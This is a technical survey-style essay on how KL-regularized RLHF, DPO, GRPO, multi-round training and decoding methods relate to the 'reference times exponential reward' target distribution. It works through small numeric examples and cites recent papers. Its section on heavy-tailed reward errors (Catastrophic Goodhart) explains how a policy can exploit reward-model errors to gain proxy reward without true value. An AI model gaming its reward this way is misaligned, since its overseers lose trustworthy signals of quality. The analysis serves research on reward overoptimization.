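Even a perfect fit to the pairwise percentages wouldn't show which raters prefer which response. If half the raters always choose A and half always choose B, the data look the same as if every rater flipped a coin. A single reward scores A and B equally in both cases, although in the first, a model given each user's preference could satisfy everyone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

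Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined how much raters disagree in two datasets that record individual judgements. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Excluding cases where every preference was slight or a tie, raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In samples the researchers read by hand, level of detail contributed to about 40% of disagreements, and errors in the responses contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most disagreement came from differences in taste or ambiguous prompts rather than careless rating.

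Standard reward models mostly failed to capture this. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave the better response an average probability of 0.79 when raters agreed, and it was similarly decisive when they were split. Part of the cause is that a majority vote records a 60–40 split as 100–0. But when Zhang and colleagues trained models on every individual label, the models still failed to separate split pairs from agreed ones. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards for each response separated them better. In the 60–40 example, a reward model may therefore give a reward difference well above 0.41, and a small β then magnifies the excess too.

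### Errors with heavy tails

Reward models also make errors that don't come from disagreement among raters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the error, and ask whether a KL penalty keeps the error under control. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their answer depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws such as 1/t³ have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

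Suppose that under the reference model the probability of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³, so rewards above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this probability to 1% gains about 10 or more in average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that raises the probability of rewards above a million to 0.1% gains 1,000 or more, with a divergence of 0.03. With still higher thresholds and smaller probabilities, the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. If the tail were exponential, e^(−t), the first policy would have a divergence of about 10.

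The true value, V, doesn't rise with the proxy reward. As the divergence approaches zero, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model in nearly every case, and if V has a light tail, any increase in its average over the reference model's also approaches zero. The result assumes that the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean under the reference model, that V is light-tailed, and that the reward depends only on the finished text, as in RLHF. It doesn't require error and value to be independent.

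The product formula fails under these conditions because a heavy upper tail makes Z infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum and there is no target distribution. This can't happen to a model with a limited response length, because it has only finitely many possible texts and therefore a highest reward. But if that reward is large enough, policies like those in the example can still score extremely well.

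Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average true value under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, the proxy reward U has a continuous distribution, and V has no upper limit. The result depends on independence. In one of their examples, the value is normally distributed, and the error averages zero at every value but can be large only when the value is mediocre. Selecting for an extremely high proxy reward then mostly finds mediocre responses with large positive errors.

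They tested the tails of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's rewards were approximately normal, and Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 more realistic texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's rewards also looked light-tailed. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best had a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 but produce a KL divergence of 13.35. This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic errors in those two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the tails of the total reward are only indirect evidence about the tails of its error.

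Even where such policies exist, training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during training, which might also raise the true value. But light tails don't make the KL penalty a sufficient safeguard either. In earlier experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality eventually declines as a policy is optimized further from its starting point against an imperfect reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and value are not independent in practice, so the responses a reward model overrates most are often bad ones.

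Capping the reward keeps its distribution from having heavy tails, and RLVR rewards are already capped when the checker gives only 0 or 1. But a cap can introduce error when real outcomes have heavy tails. For example, a trading system with capped rewards may receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

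## Whether training reaches the optimum

Even a perfect reward model only defines a target distribution, which training must then adjust the network's parameters to match. Nobody can do this exactly, because the objective is a sum over every possible response, so training algorithms work from samples. Several popular ones also optimise a slightly different objective from the one in the proof.

### Learning from sampled responses

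OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), and DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In both, the model generates responses to a prompt and a reward model or checker scores them. The algorithm then raises the log-probability of responses that score above a baseline, such as the average, and lowers that of the rest. Each response's contribution to the update is proportional to its advantage, which is its score minus the baseline. Averaged over many samples, these contributions follow the gradient of the average reward.

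The standard way to include the penalty, according to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is to subtract it from the reward, so that each response scores

r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

In the three-response example, this score was 0.77 for A, B and C once the policy reached the target. At that point no response scores above the average, so the expected update is zero. With enough samples and steps, this procedure should settle at the target.

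Developers often stop training before the optimum, since true quality can decline when a policy optimises an imperfect reward for too long. Stopping early is not generally equivalent to reaching the optimum with a larger β, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the policy has one adjustable logit for each response and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient for each logit is then π(y) times the response's advantage. At the start the average reward is 0.5, so the gradients are −0.30 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.15 for C. C has three times B's advantage but is three times rarer, so both logits rise equally. Under the product formula, C's logit would gain twice as much on A's as B's would, for any β. Networks share parameters between responses, so their steps differ from these, but they too learn little from responses they rarely generate.

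Two other features of these algorithms affect the result. The first is clipping, which allows several updates on one batch of responses. Once a token's probability has moved by a set margin, often 20%, in the direction given by the sign of its advantage, the token stops contributing to the gradient. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore stops gaining at about 0.012 on the first batch, and needs about 23 batches to reach 0.6 at that rate. The margin is relative to the policy that generated the batch, whereas the KL penalty is relative to the reference. Clipping therefore slows training but does not keep the policy near the reference over a long run.

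The other feature is how GRPO scales advantages. It compares each response with a group of responses to the same prompt and usually divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After the division, the advantage of a correct answer is 2 higher than that of a wrong one if the model solves the problem half the time, and about 10 higher if it solves it 1% of the time. This amounts to using a different β for each prompt and changing it as the model improves, so the run has no fixed target.

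### Errors in the gradient of the penalty

The KL divergence is also an average over all responses, and training has to estimate it from samples. Three estimates are in common use. With u standing for π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

In an earlier example, the reference model gave "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, the trained policy gave them 0.9 and 0.1, and the divergence was 0.37. The estimates for that case are:

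| Estimate | If the sample is "yes" | If the sample is "no" | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

Both k1 and k3 are correct on average. Many practitioners prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that a correct estimate of the divergence can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy's parameters changes both the estimate for each response and how often the policy produces that response. If a programmer adds the estimate to the training loss and lets the software differentiate it, the gradient includes only the change in the estimate. They found this error in open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

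The effect of the KL penalty depends on how it is estimated. With the k1 estimate in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages exactly zero. It pushes down every sampled response equally, and these pushes cancel on average because the probabilities must sum to one. The penalty then adds noise to training without restraining the model.

With k3 in the loss, training pushes up the probability of each sampled response with weight u, which is 0.56 for "yes" and 5 for "no". Multiplying each weight by how often the policy produces that response gives 0.5 for both, as if the model were training on samples from the reference. This pulls the policy back toward the reference, but it is the gradient of D_KL(π_ref ‖ π) rather than D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

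Unlike the other two estimators, k2 gives a biased estimate of the KL divergence but an unbiased estimate of its gradient, as long as the samples come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that k2's gradient also becomes biased when the samples come from an older copy of the model, though generally less than the gradients of the other two.

Tang and Munos give the optimum for the swapped penalty:

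π_rev(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reference probability is still a factor, but the exponential has gone. In the three-response example at β = 1, this optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, while the target gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At β = 0.1 both put most of the probability on C. The swapped version leaves 3% on A, however, and the target leaves about one part in 80 million. A model that reached the swapped optimum perfectly would still not fit the claim.

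Tang and Munos trained policies on a problem with only 100 possible responses and random rewards, where the target can be computed exactly, and tracked the divergence between the policy and the target. With the correct gradient, the divergence fell and then levelled off, at a lower value when each step used more samples. With k1 or k3 in the loss, the policy got no closer to the target, and the k3 runs approached π_rev instead.

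In language models, the error from using k3 in the loss matters less if the policy stays near its reference. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and k3 gave about the same reward for a given divergence as the correct gradient. They suspect that the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal when the policy is so close to the reference. In a second experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it initially differed from greatly. The correct gradient reduced the divergence, while k3 made little progress. Imitation was even faster when the gradient also included each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens, which token-by-token losses ignore. A token-by-token loss with k3 also doesn't exactly minimize the swapped divergence for whole responses, because that divergence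 averages over responses drawn from the reference, whereas training draws them from the policy.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both possible places by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems:

| Estimate and where it goes | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
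| k1 in the loss | No | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | No | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | No | Stable |

The yes-or-no example suggests why training collapses when k3 is used in the reward. The policy has made "no" too rare, but the penalty is 2.39 for "no" and 0.14 for "yes", so training makes "no" even rarer. With k1 the penalties are −1.61 for "no" and 0.59 for "yes", which push the policy back towards the reference.

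The configuration with the correct gradient also gave the best test scores, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training subject. Those scores measure accuracy, not distance from the target. Still, the table separates models trained toward the product, using RLHF with PPO and k1 in the reward, from models trained toward a different target, using GRPO in its usual form with k3 in the loss. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes such loss terms as common in current implementations. Shah and colleagues also note that none of the four configurations is exact when the responses come from an older copy of the policy, as they do in systems that generate and train at the same time.

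### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Even with the right gradient, progress can be extremely slow. The objective J is strictly concave in the probabilities, but training adjusts the model's parameters, and J can have large flat regions in parameter space. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects these regions to low reward variance, which means that the reward differs little among the responses the current policy is likely to produce. If nearly all of those responses get the same reward, the gradient is close to zero.

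They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds however accurate the reward model is, because accuracy measures only whether it ranks pairs of responses correctly. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true quality arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrong but gives likely responses more widely separated rewards.

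Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and a reward of 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and β is 0.05. The exponential factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the target gives this response a probability of 99.8%. The reward variance at the start of training is about one millionth, and a run that samples 100,000 responses to the prompt has less than a 10% chance of sampling this one. If it is never sampled, the trained model will almost never produce it despite the target of 99.8%, unless training on other prompts happens to make it more likely.

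Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the variance a hundred times larger, but it also changes the target in the same way as dividing β by ten. Razin and colleagues therefore normalised the rewards in their experiments, so that variance would reflect separation and not scale. The experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, supported the theory, and in some cases training on a proxy reward with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward. The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and their comparison between reward models covers only policies with a separate logit for each response.

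### Direct preference optimisation

DPO avoids both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from the target formula solved for the reward, which is β times the log-ratio plus β log Z. They put this into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z cancels:

P(A over B) = σ(β log [π*(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log [π*(B)/π_ref(B)])

Replacing π* with the network and minimising the negative log-probability of the raters' choices gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

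−log σ(β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. If 60% of a very large number of raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 0.41/β, as in the target. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies given unlimited data, exact optimisation, and models that can express both the true reward and the best policy.

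With a finite dataset and one judgement per pair, DPO can overfit just as a reward model can. At β = 0.1, reducing the loss on a pair to 0.13 requires changing the odds between the two texts by a factor of 485 million. After fitting the reward model, RLHF at least applies the KL penalty to responses the policy generates, a step DPO lacks.

DPO also leaves the probabilities of responses absent from the data undetermined. Suppose raters compare only A and B in the three-response example. With unlimited comparisons at β = 1, DPO correctly makes B 1.36 times as likely as A but doesn't determine C's probability. A policy with probabilities of 0.42, 0.58 and 0 for A, B and C has the same loss as one with 0.004, 0.006 and 0.99, while the target gives C 0.34. For the same reason, the loss can fall while the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, with the lost probability going to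 texts nobody rated. The comparisons can determine the whole policy only if they link all the responses, directly or through others.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also fail with unlimited data and a uniform reference. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its log-ratios usually can't match the true rewards. DPO then finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

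In their example, responses D, E and F have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The policy can make D more likely only by making E less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between D and F, DPO raises θ to fit them, and E, the best response, becomes less likely. At β = 10, the probabilities go from a third each to about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.97. Penalised reinforcement learning with the same policy and the true reward would lower θ slightly and raise the average to 2.02. A one-parameter policy exaggerates the problem, and the analysis assumes a large β. But their corrected version of DPO consistently did better than the original on held-out human preferences, which suggests that the misfit matters in real models too.

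Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition. They claim that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair in the data,

log [π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)] > −[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]/β

In other words, the target itself has to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. For C against A in the three-response example, the left side is −1.79. The right side is −2 at β = 1, so the condition holds, and −1 at β = 2, so it fails.

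The "only if" is hard to accept. At β = 2, the target's log-odds for C against A are −1.79 + 1 = −0.79, so A remains more likely even though C has the higher reward. With unlimited comparisons, DPO's loss is lowest at the same log-odds, so both methods put A and C in the wrong order. The Bradley–Terry substitution uses only the difference between the log-ratios, which has the right sign in both cases.

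The condition is better read as a warning about the target that both methods share. When the reference strongly favours the rejected response, DPO's loss can fall substantially while the model still prefers that response. To address this, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation, which adds a term that rewards ranking the chosen response above the rejected one. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user requests, it raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The added term also makes each log-ratio depend on the policy's own probabilities, so the optimum is no longer the reference times an exponential of the reward.

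### A comparison with the target in a language model

Few experiments compare a trained language model with its target directly. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) did so in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, using GPT-2 Large, which they trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward was the log-odds from a sentiment classifier, so they knew it exactly. For a prompt about a hit film, they drew 256 continuations from the reference model. They used the reward and reference probability of each to estimate Z and calculate how much the target raises or lowers each continuation's probability. They then compared these changes with the ones the trained policies had made.

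In the paper that introduced EXO, DPO gave too much probability to continuations that were unlikely under the reference model. EXO minimises D_KL(π ‖ π*) directly, and it matched the target π* closely among continuations that were likely under the reference model. The paper attributes DPO's poorer fit to minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, which matters only because the network can't represent the target exactly. It cites a proof that models which generate one token at a time can't represent every distribution of this kind.

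This is the most direct evidence of the group, but it is narrow. It consists of smoothed curves for individual prompts, from a small model with a simple reward. All the samples come from the reference model, so they provide little evidence about texts that training made common but the reference almost never writes. IBM Research's *BRAIn* also trains a model to imitate the target, weighting each sampled response to correct for how often the sampling model produces it. Its evaluation compares output quality with that of DPO, but quality can improve without a closer match to the target.

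### Several stages, resets and no penalty

Everything so far concerns one round of training, and most recent models go through several. Suppose each round has its own reward r_k and weight β_k, uses the previous round's finished model as its reference, and reaches its optimum. The first round gives π_1 ∝ π_0 exp(r_1/β_1), where ∝ means equal after rescaling. Using π_1 as the reference in the second round gives π_2 ∝ π_0 exp(r_1/β_1 + r_2/β_2). After K rounds,

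π_K(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(Σ_k r_k(y)/β_k)

The exponents add, so the order of the rounds makes no difference. Suppose a second round in the three-response example gives C a reward of −2 for being unsafe and gives the others 0, with β = 0.5. The final probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.42, 0.57 and 0.01. If the second round had kept π_0 as its reference and used π_1 only as a starting point, the first reward would have had no effect on the final probabilities, which would have been 0.67, 0.33 and 0.002. Applying the formula to a model therefore requires knowing which reference each round used.

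Some training recipes replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy but keep the reward the same. If training reaches the optimum before each replacement, K rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/K. Ten rounds at β = 1 would take C from 0.10 to more than 99.9%, even though the penalty looks moderate in each round.

The product formula doesn't carry through supervised fine-tuning, which Fan describes as fitting the network to the distribution of the example responses. At the optimum, the network reproduces that distribution whatever model it started from, so the earlier factors disappear and no separate reward replaces them. A short supervised round leaves much of the earlier model intact, but the formula doesn't give the amount. For a model like DeepSeek R1, which alternated between supervised training and reinforcement learning, the product can start only from the model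 produced by the last supervised round. The exception is supervised training on the reference model's own responses, each weighted by exp(r/β), which Fan shows fits the network to the target itself.

Without the KL penalty, many policies are equally optimal, and the course of training determines which one the model approaches. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, wrong answers have the remaining 0.6, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the penalty, the target keeps the two correct answers at a ratio of three to one. Without it, if the policy has one logit for each correct answer and one for all wrong answers, and follows the exact gradient of the average reward, the more common correct answer gains faster. The ratio is about 24 to one by the time the policy is right 99% of the time, and it keeps growing, so the final ratio depends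 on when training stops.

Recent recipes differ in whether and how they use KL regularisation. Shah and colleagues call it ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models, though they don't survey individual recipes. DeepSeek R1 (2025) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) both include a KL term in the loss. DAPO, a 2025 recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it. Nvidia's ProRL, also from 2025, keeps the term but periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy.

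## How decoding turns the model's probabilities into outputs

Most of the usual ways of picking tokens change how often whole responses appear, so even if a model matched its target distribution exactly, users would usually see responses drawn from a different distribution.

### What the target requires of each token

Write V(s) for the value that appeared as Q in the derivation of the target: β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing the partial response s. For a complete response, V is the reward. The target's probability for the next token a is

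π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp[(V(s followed by a) − V(s))/β]

In the three-response example at β = 1, the target starts with "Yes" 72% of the time, and V after "Yes" is 1.357. The probability of finishing with C after "Yes" rises from 0.25 to 0.25 × exp(2 − 1.357), or 0.475. C's probability under the target is therefore 0.72 × 0.475, or 0.34.

This works for any response because every V in the sum cancels except the first, which is β log Z, and the last, which is the reward. The tokens' log-ratios therefore add up to r/β − log Z, an identity that *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) calls standard. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the learned reward in RLHF arrives only at the last token. Until then, a token's log-ratio measures how much that token changes the response's prospects.

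A simpler rule would weight each token by the average reward of the responses that follow it. Suppose the reference model starts equally often with token X and token Y. X always leads to a reward of 1, while Y leads to a reward of 3 one time in ten and otherwise to 0, an average of 0.3. At β = 0.5, the simpler rule gives Y a probability of 20%, but the target gives it 85%. The average is calculated over the reference model's own endings, whereas the target also changes the probabilities of later tokens, so 98% of its responses that start with Y earn the reward of 3.

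*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses this average as its value function to steer a model without changing its parameters. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that the product of token distributions optimised this way generally isn't the target distribution for whole responses. Training a reward model on partial responses doesn't remove the problem. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that sampling with such a model gives a ratio of two different RLHF policies, and that a token-by-token policy equivalent to a single RLHF policy is intractable.

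V is hard to compute because it depends on every possible ending. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show how to convert any distribution over responses into next-token probabilities by working backwards from the endings, but the number of endings grows exponentially with length. They use this growth to explain why developers who already know the formula for the optimum still train a network to approximate those probabilities.

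One method gets the missing information from a smaller model. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a small model with DPO and let it propose tokens, which a large untuned model accepts or rejects. The method uses the ratio between the small model's probabilities after and before DPO in place of the reward factor. They prove that the output follows the large model's target if the small model has reached its own, a condition they describe as hard to verify. The formula above suggests a second condition, that both models would finish each response the same way. The small model's ratios contain a V based on how the small model would finish the response, so they are wrong for the large model if it would finish differently.

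### Temperature and nucleus sampling

Ordinary decoding adjusts the next-token probabilities directly, without using rewards. Dividing the network's token scores by a temperature τ before the softmax has the same effect as raising every token probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. As the temperature approaches zero, decoding becomes greedy, which means it always takes the most probable token.

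Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9, the first two tokens in the example total only 0.8, so the third stays too, and the probabilities become 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. The method is meant to remove the thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but have enough combined probability that one will often appear in a long response. If they total 2% of the probability at each step, a 200-token response sampled without this cutoff has a 98% chance of containing at least one.

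Nucleus sampling gives zero probability to any response that contains a discarded token, whereas the target gives some probability to every response the reference model can write. Nucleus sampling also changes the odds between the responses it allows. Suppose two 100-token responses contain only kept tokens, and the kept tokens hold 92% of the probability at each step of the first response and 98% at each step of the second. Rescaling then multiplies the odds of the first against the second by about 550.

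Lowering the temperature and lowering β both concentrate the probabilities, but a lower β sharpens only the reward factor. Temperature acts on the trained model's whole probability, so lowering it sharpens the reference factor too. In the three-response example, the target at β = 1 is 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 for A, B and C. Halving β changes these to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. Squaring the target probabilities and rescaling them, as a temperature of 0.5 would do if each response were a single token, gives 0.23, 0.42 and 0.35. C hardly gains from the lower temperature, despite having the highest reward, because the reference model rarely produces it.

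Even at a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded, the text may not come from exactly the distribution that training produced. Zhang notes that generation software has its own quantisation and numerical routines, so its probabilities differ from the training software's even with identical parameters.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening responses

Applying a temperature to each token of a multi-token response is different from applying it to the whole response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A leads to three equally likely endings, and B leads to one. The complete responses have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

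Squaring the probabilities of the full responses gives 0.04 three times and 0.16 once, so B has 57% of the probability after rescaling. Squaring the first token's probabilities instead gives 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, which leaves B with 31%. Squaring the second token's probabilities doesn't change this, because A's three endings remain equally likely. With fourth powers, B gets 84% when full responses are sharpened and 16% when each token is sharpened separately. Greedy decoding picks A and then one of its endings, so it produces a response with a probability of 0.2 and misses the one with 0.4.

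Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that sharpening whole responses is equivalent to low-temperature sampling. Sharpening weights a token by the sum of the powers of its complete responses' probabilities, while temperature weights it by the power of their sum. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several later papers that demonstrate the difference. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) reports from earlier work that the exact next-token rule for sharpened responses multiplies the low-temperature weight by a factor for the quality of what can follow. Here that factor is 1/3 for A, whose endings split the probability three ways, and 1 for B. Multiplying the low-temperature weights of 0.36 and 0.16 by these factors gives 0.12 and 0.16, so B again has a probability of 57%.

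The factor does the same work as V. Raising a distribution p to a power α above 1 is in fact a case of the product formula, because

p^α = p × exp[(α − 1) log p]

This is the target for a reference model p when the reward is the response's own log-probability and β is 1/(α − 1).

### Sampling from a power of the base distribution

Karan and Du used this distribution to test how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning they could get by changing only how they sampled from a model without that training. They chose α = 4. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities. The procedure generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and regenerates everything from that position to the end of the block. It accepts the new version with a probability that depends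 on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities, each raised to the fourth power, corrected for how likely the procedure is to propose each version. After ten attempts, it moves to the next block. With unlimited attempts, the results would follow the power distribution exactly.

They compared this with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling, and the same models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct single answers on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

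| Model | Test | Ordinary | Low temperature | Power | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

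Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beat it on programming. The headline figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. In every row of the results, lowering the temperature alone produces roughly 60% to 80% of the gain over ordinary sampling. The largest margin over GRPO, 59.8 points, is on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which GRPO had made worse at programming. Karan and Du list this model as a base model, but it is instruction-tuned.

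No reward model or checker took part in the sampling. On these problems the Qwen models already gave higher probability to better solutions, so exaggerating those differences in probability raised accuracy almost as much as training did. The GRPO model's responses were also concentrated among those that were most likely under the original model. Accurate outputs are therefore weak evidence that a model's distribution contains the product formula's separate reward factor, since a higher power of the base likelihood can produce them too.

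On MATH500, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later versions mostly rewrite from points where the next token is most uncertain, since rewriting from a point where one token was much more likely than the others rarely changes much. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, restarts at high-uncertainty points instead of random ones.

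### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-n sampling does use a reward. The reference model generates n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Return to the three-response example, where A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and let n be 4. The user receives A only if all four samples are A, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or 0.13. The probability that none of the four is C is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. That leaves 0.53 for B and 0.34 for C. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula for responses with distinct rewards:

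π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the probability that a reference sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower.

No value of β gives these probabilities. The rewards are evenly spaced, so under the product formula the log-ratios would be evenly spaced too. Best-of-4 gives log-ratios of −1.53, 0.56 and 1.24. The step from A to B would need a β of 0.48, and the step from B to C would need a β of 1.49.

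The mismatch arises because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so raising C's reward from 2 to 200 would change nothing. When each response is individually rare, as long texts are, the formula is approximately π_ref(y) × n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(y) is the response's rank among reference samples. This is still the reference probability times a preference factor, but the factor depends on a power of that rank, not an exponential of the reward. The factor also can't exceed n, so best-of-4 could raise a one-in-a-million response to at most four in a million, whereas the target in an earlier example raised it to 99.8%.

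If a checker scores answers only 0 or 1 and ties are broken at random, best-of-n matches a target for each prompt, because it raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. But the matching β depends on how hard the prompt is. With n = 4, β is about 0.37 when the reference model is right half the time and 0.64 when it is right a tenth of the time.

Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model, not its exact value as many papers state. For n = 4 the bound is 0.64, and the actual divergence in the three-response example is 0.52. With two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the bound grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the actual divergence when the samples are unlikely to contain duplicates, as with essays but not yes-or-no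 questions. If no response has a probability above one in a million and n is 100, the error is at most 0.02.

Best-of-n still trades reward against divergence very efficiently. In the example, its average reward is 1.21, compared with 1.26 for the target with the same divergence (β of about 0.76). But that target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.19, 0.36 and 0.45, while best-of-n gives them 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. Researchers often compare methods by plotting reward against divergence, and two methods can be close together on such a plot but produce quite different distributions.

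*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) modifies best-of-n slightly by picking one of the n samples at random, with probabilities given by a softmax of their rewards divided by a constant λ. This is the closest method in practice to literally multiplying base likelihood by a preference softmax, but the softmax covers only the n samples instead of all possible texts. The divergence between the resulting distribution and the target with β = λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n. At λ = 1 and n = 4, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22, about halfway from the reference to the target.

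The number of samples this takes depends heavily on λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the divergence of the target from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. By this bound, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes 14 samples at λ = 0.5 but about 55,000 at λ = 0.1. This is because a selection rule can only return responses that the reference model generated.

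### What counts as the response

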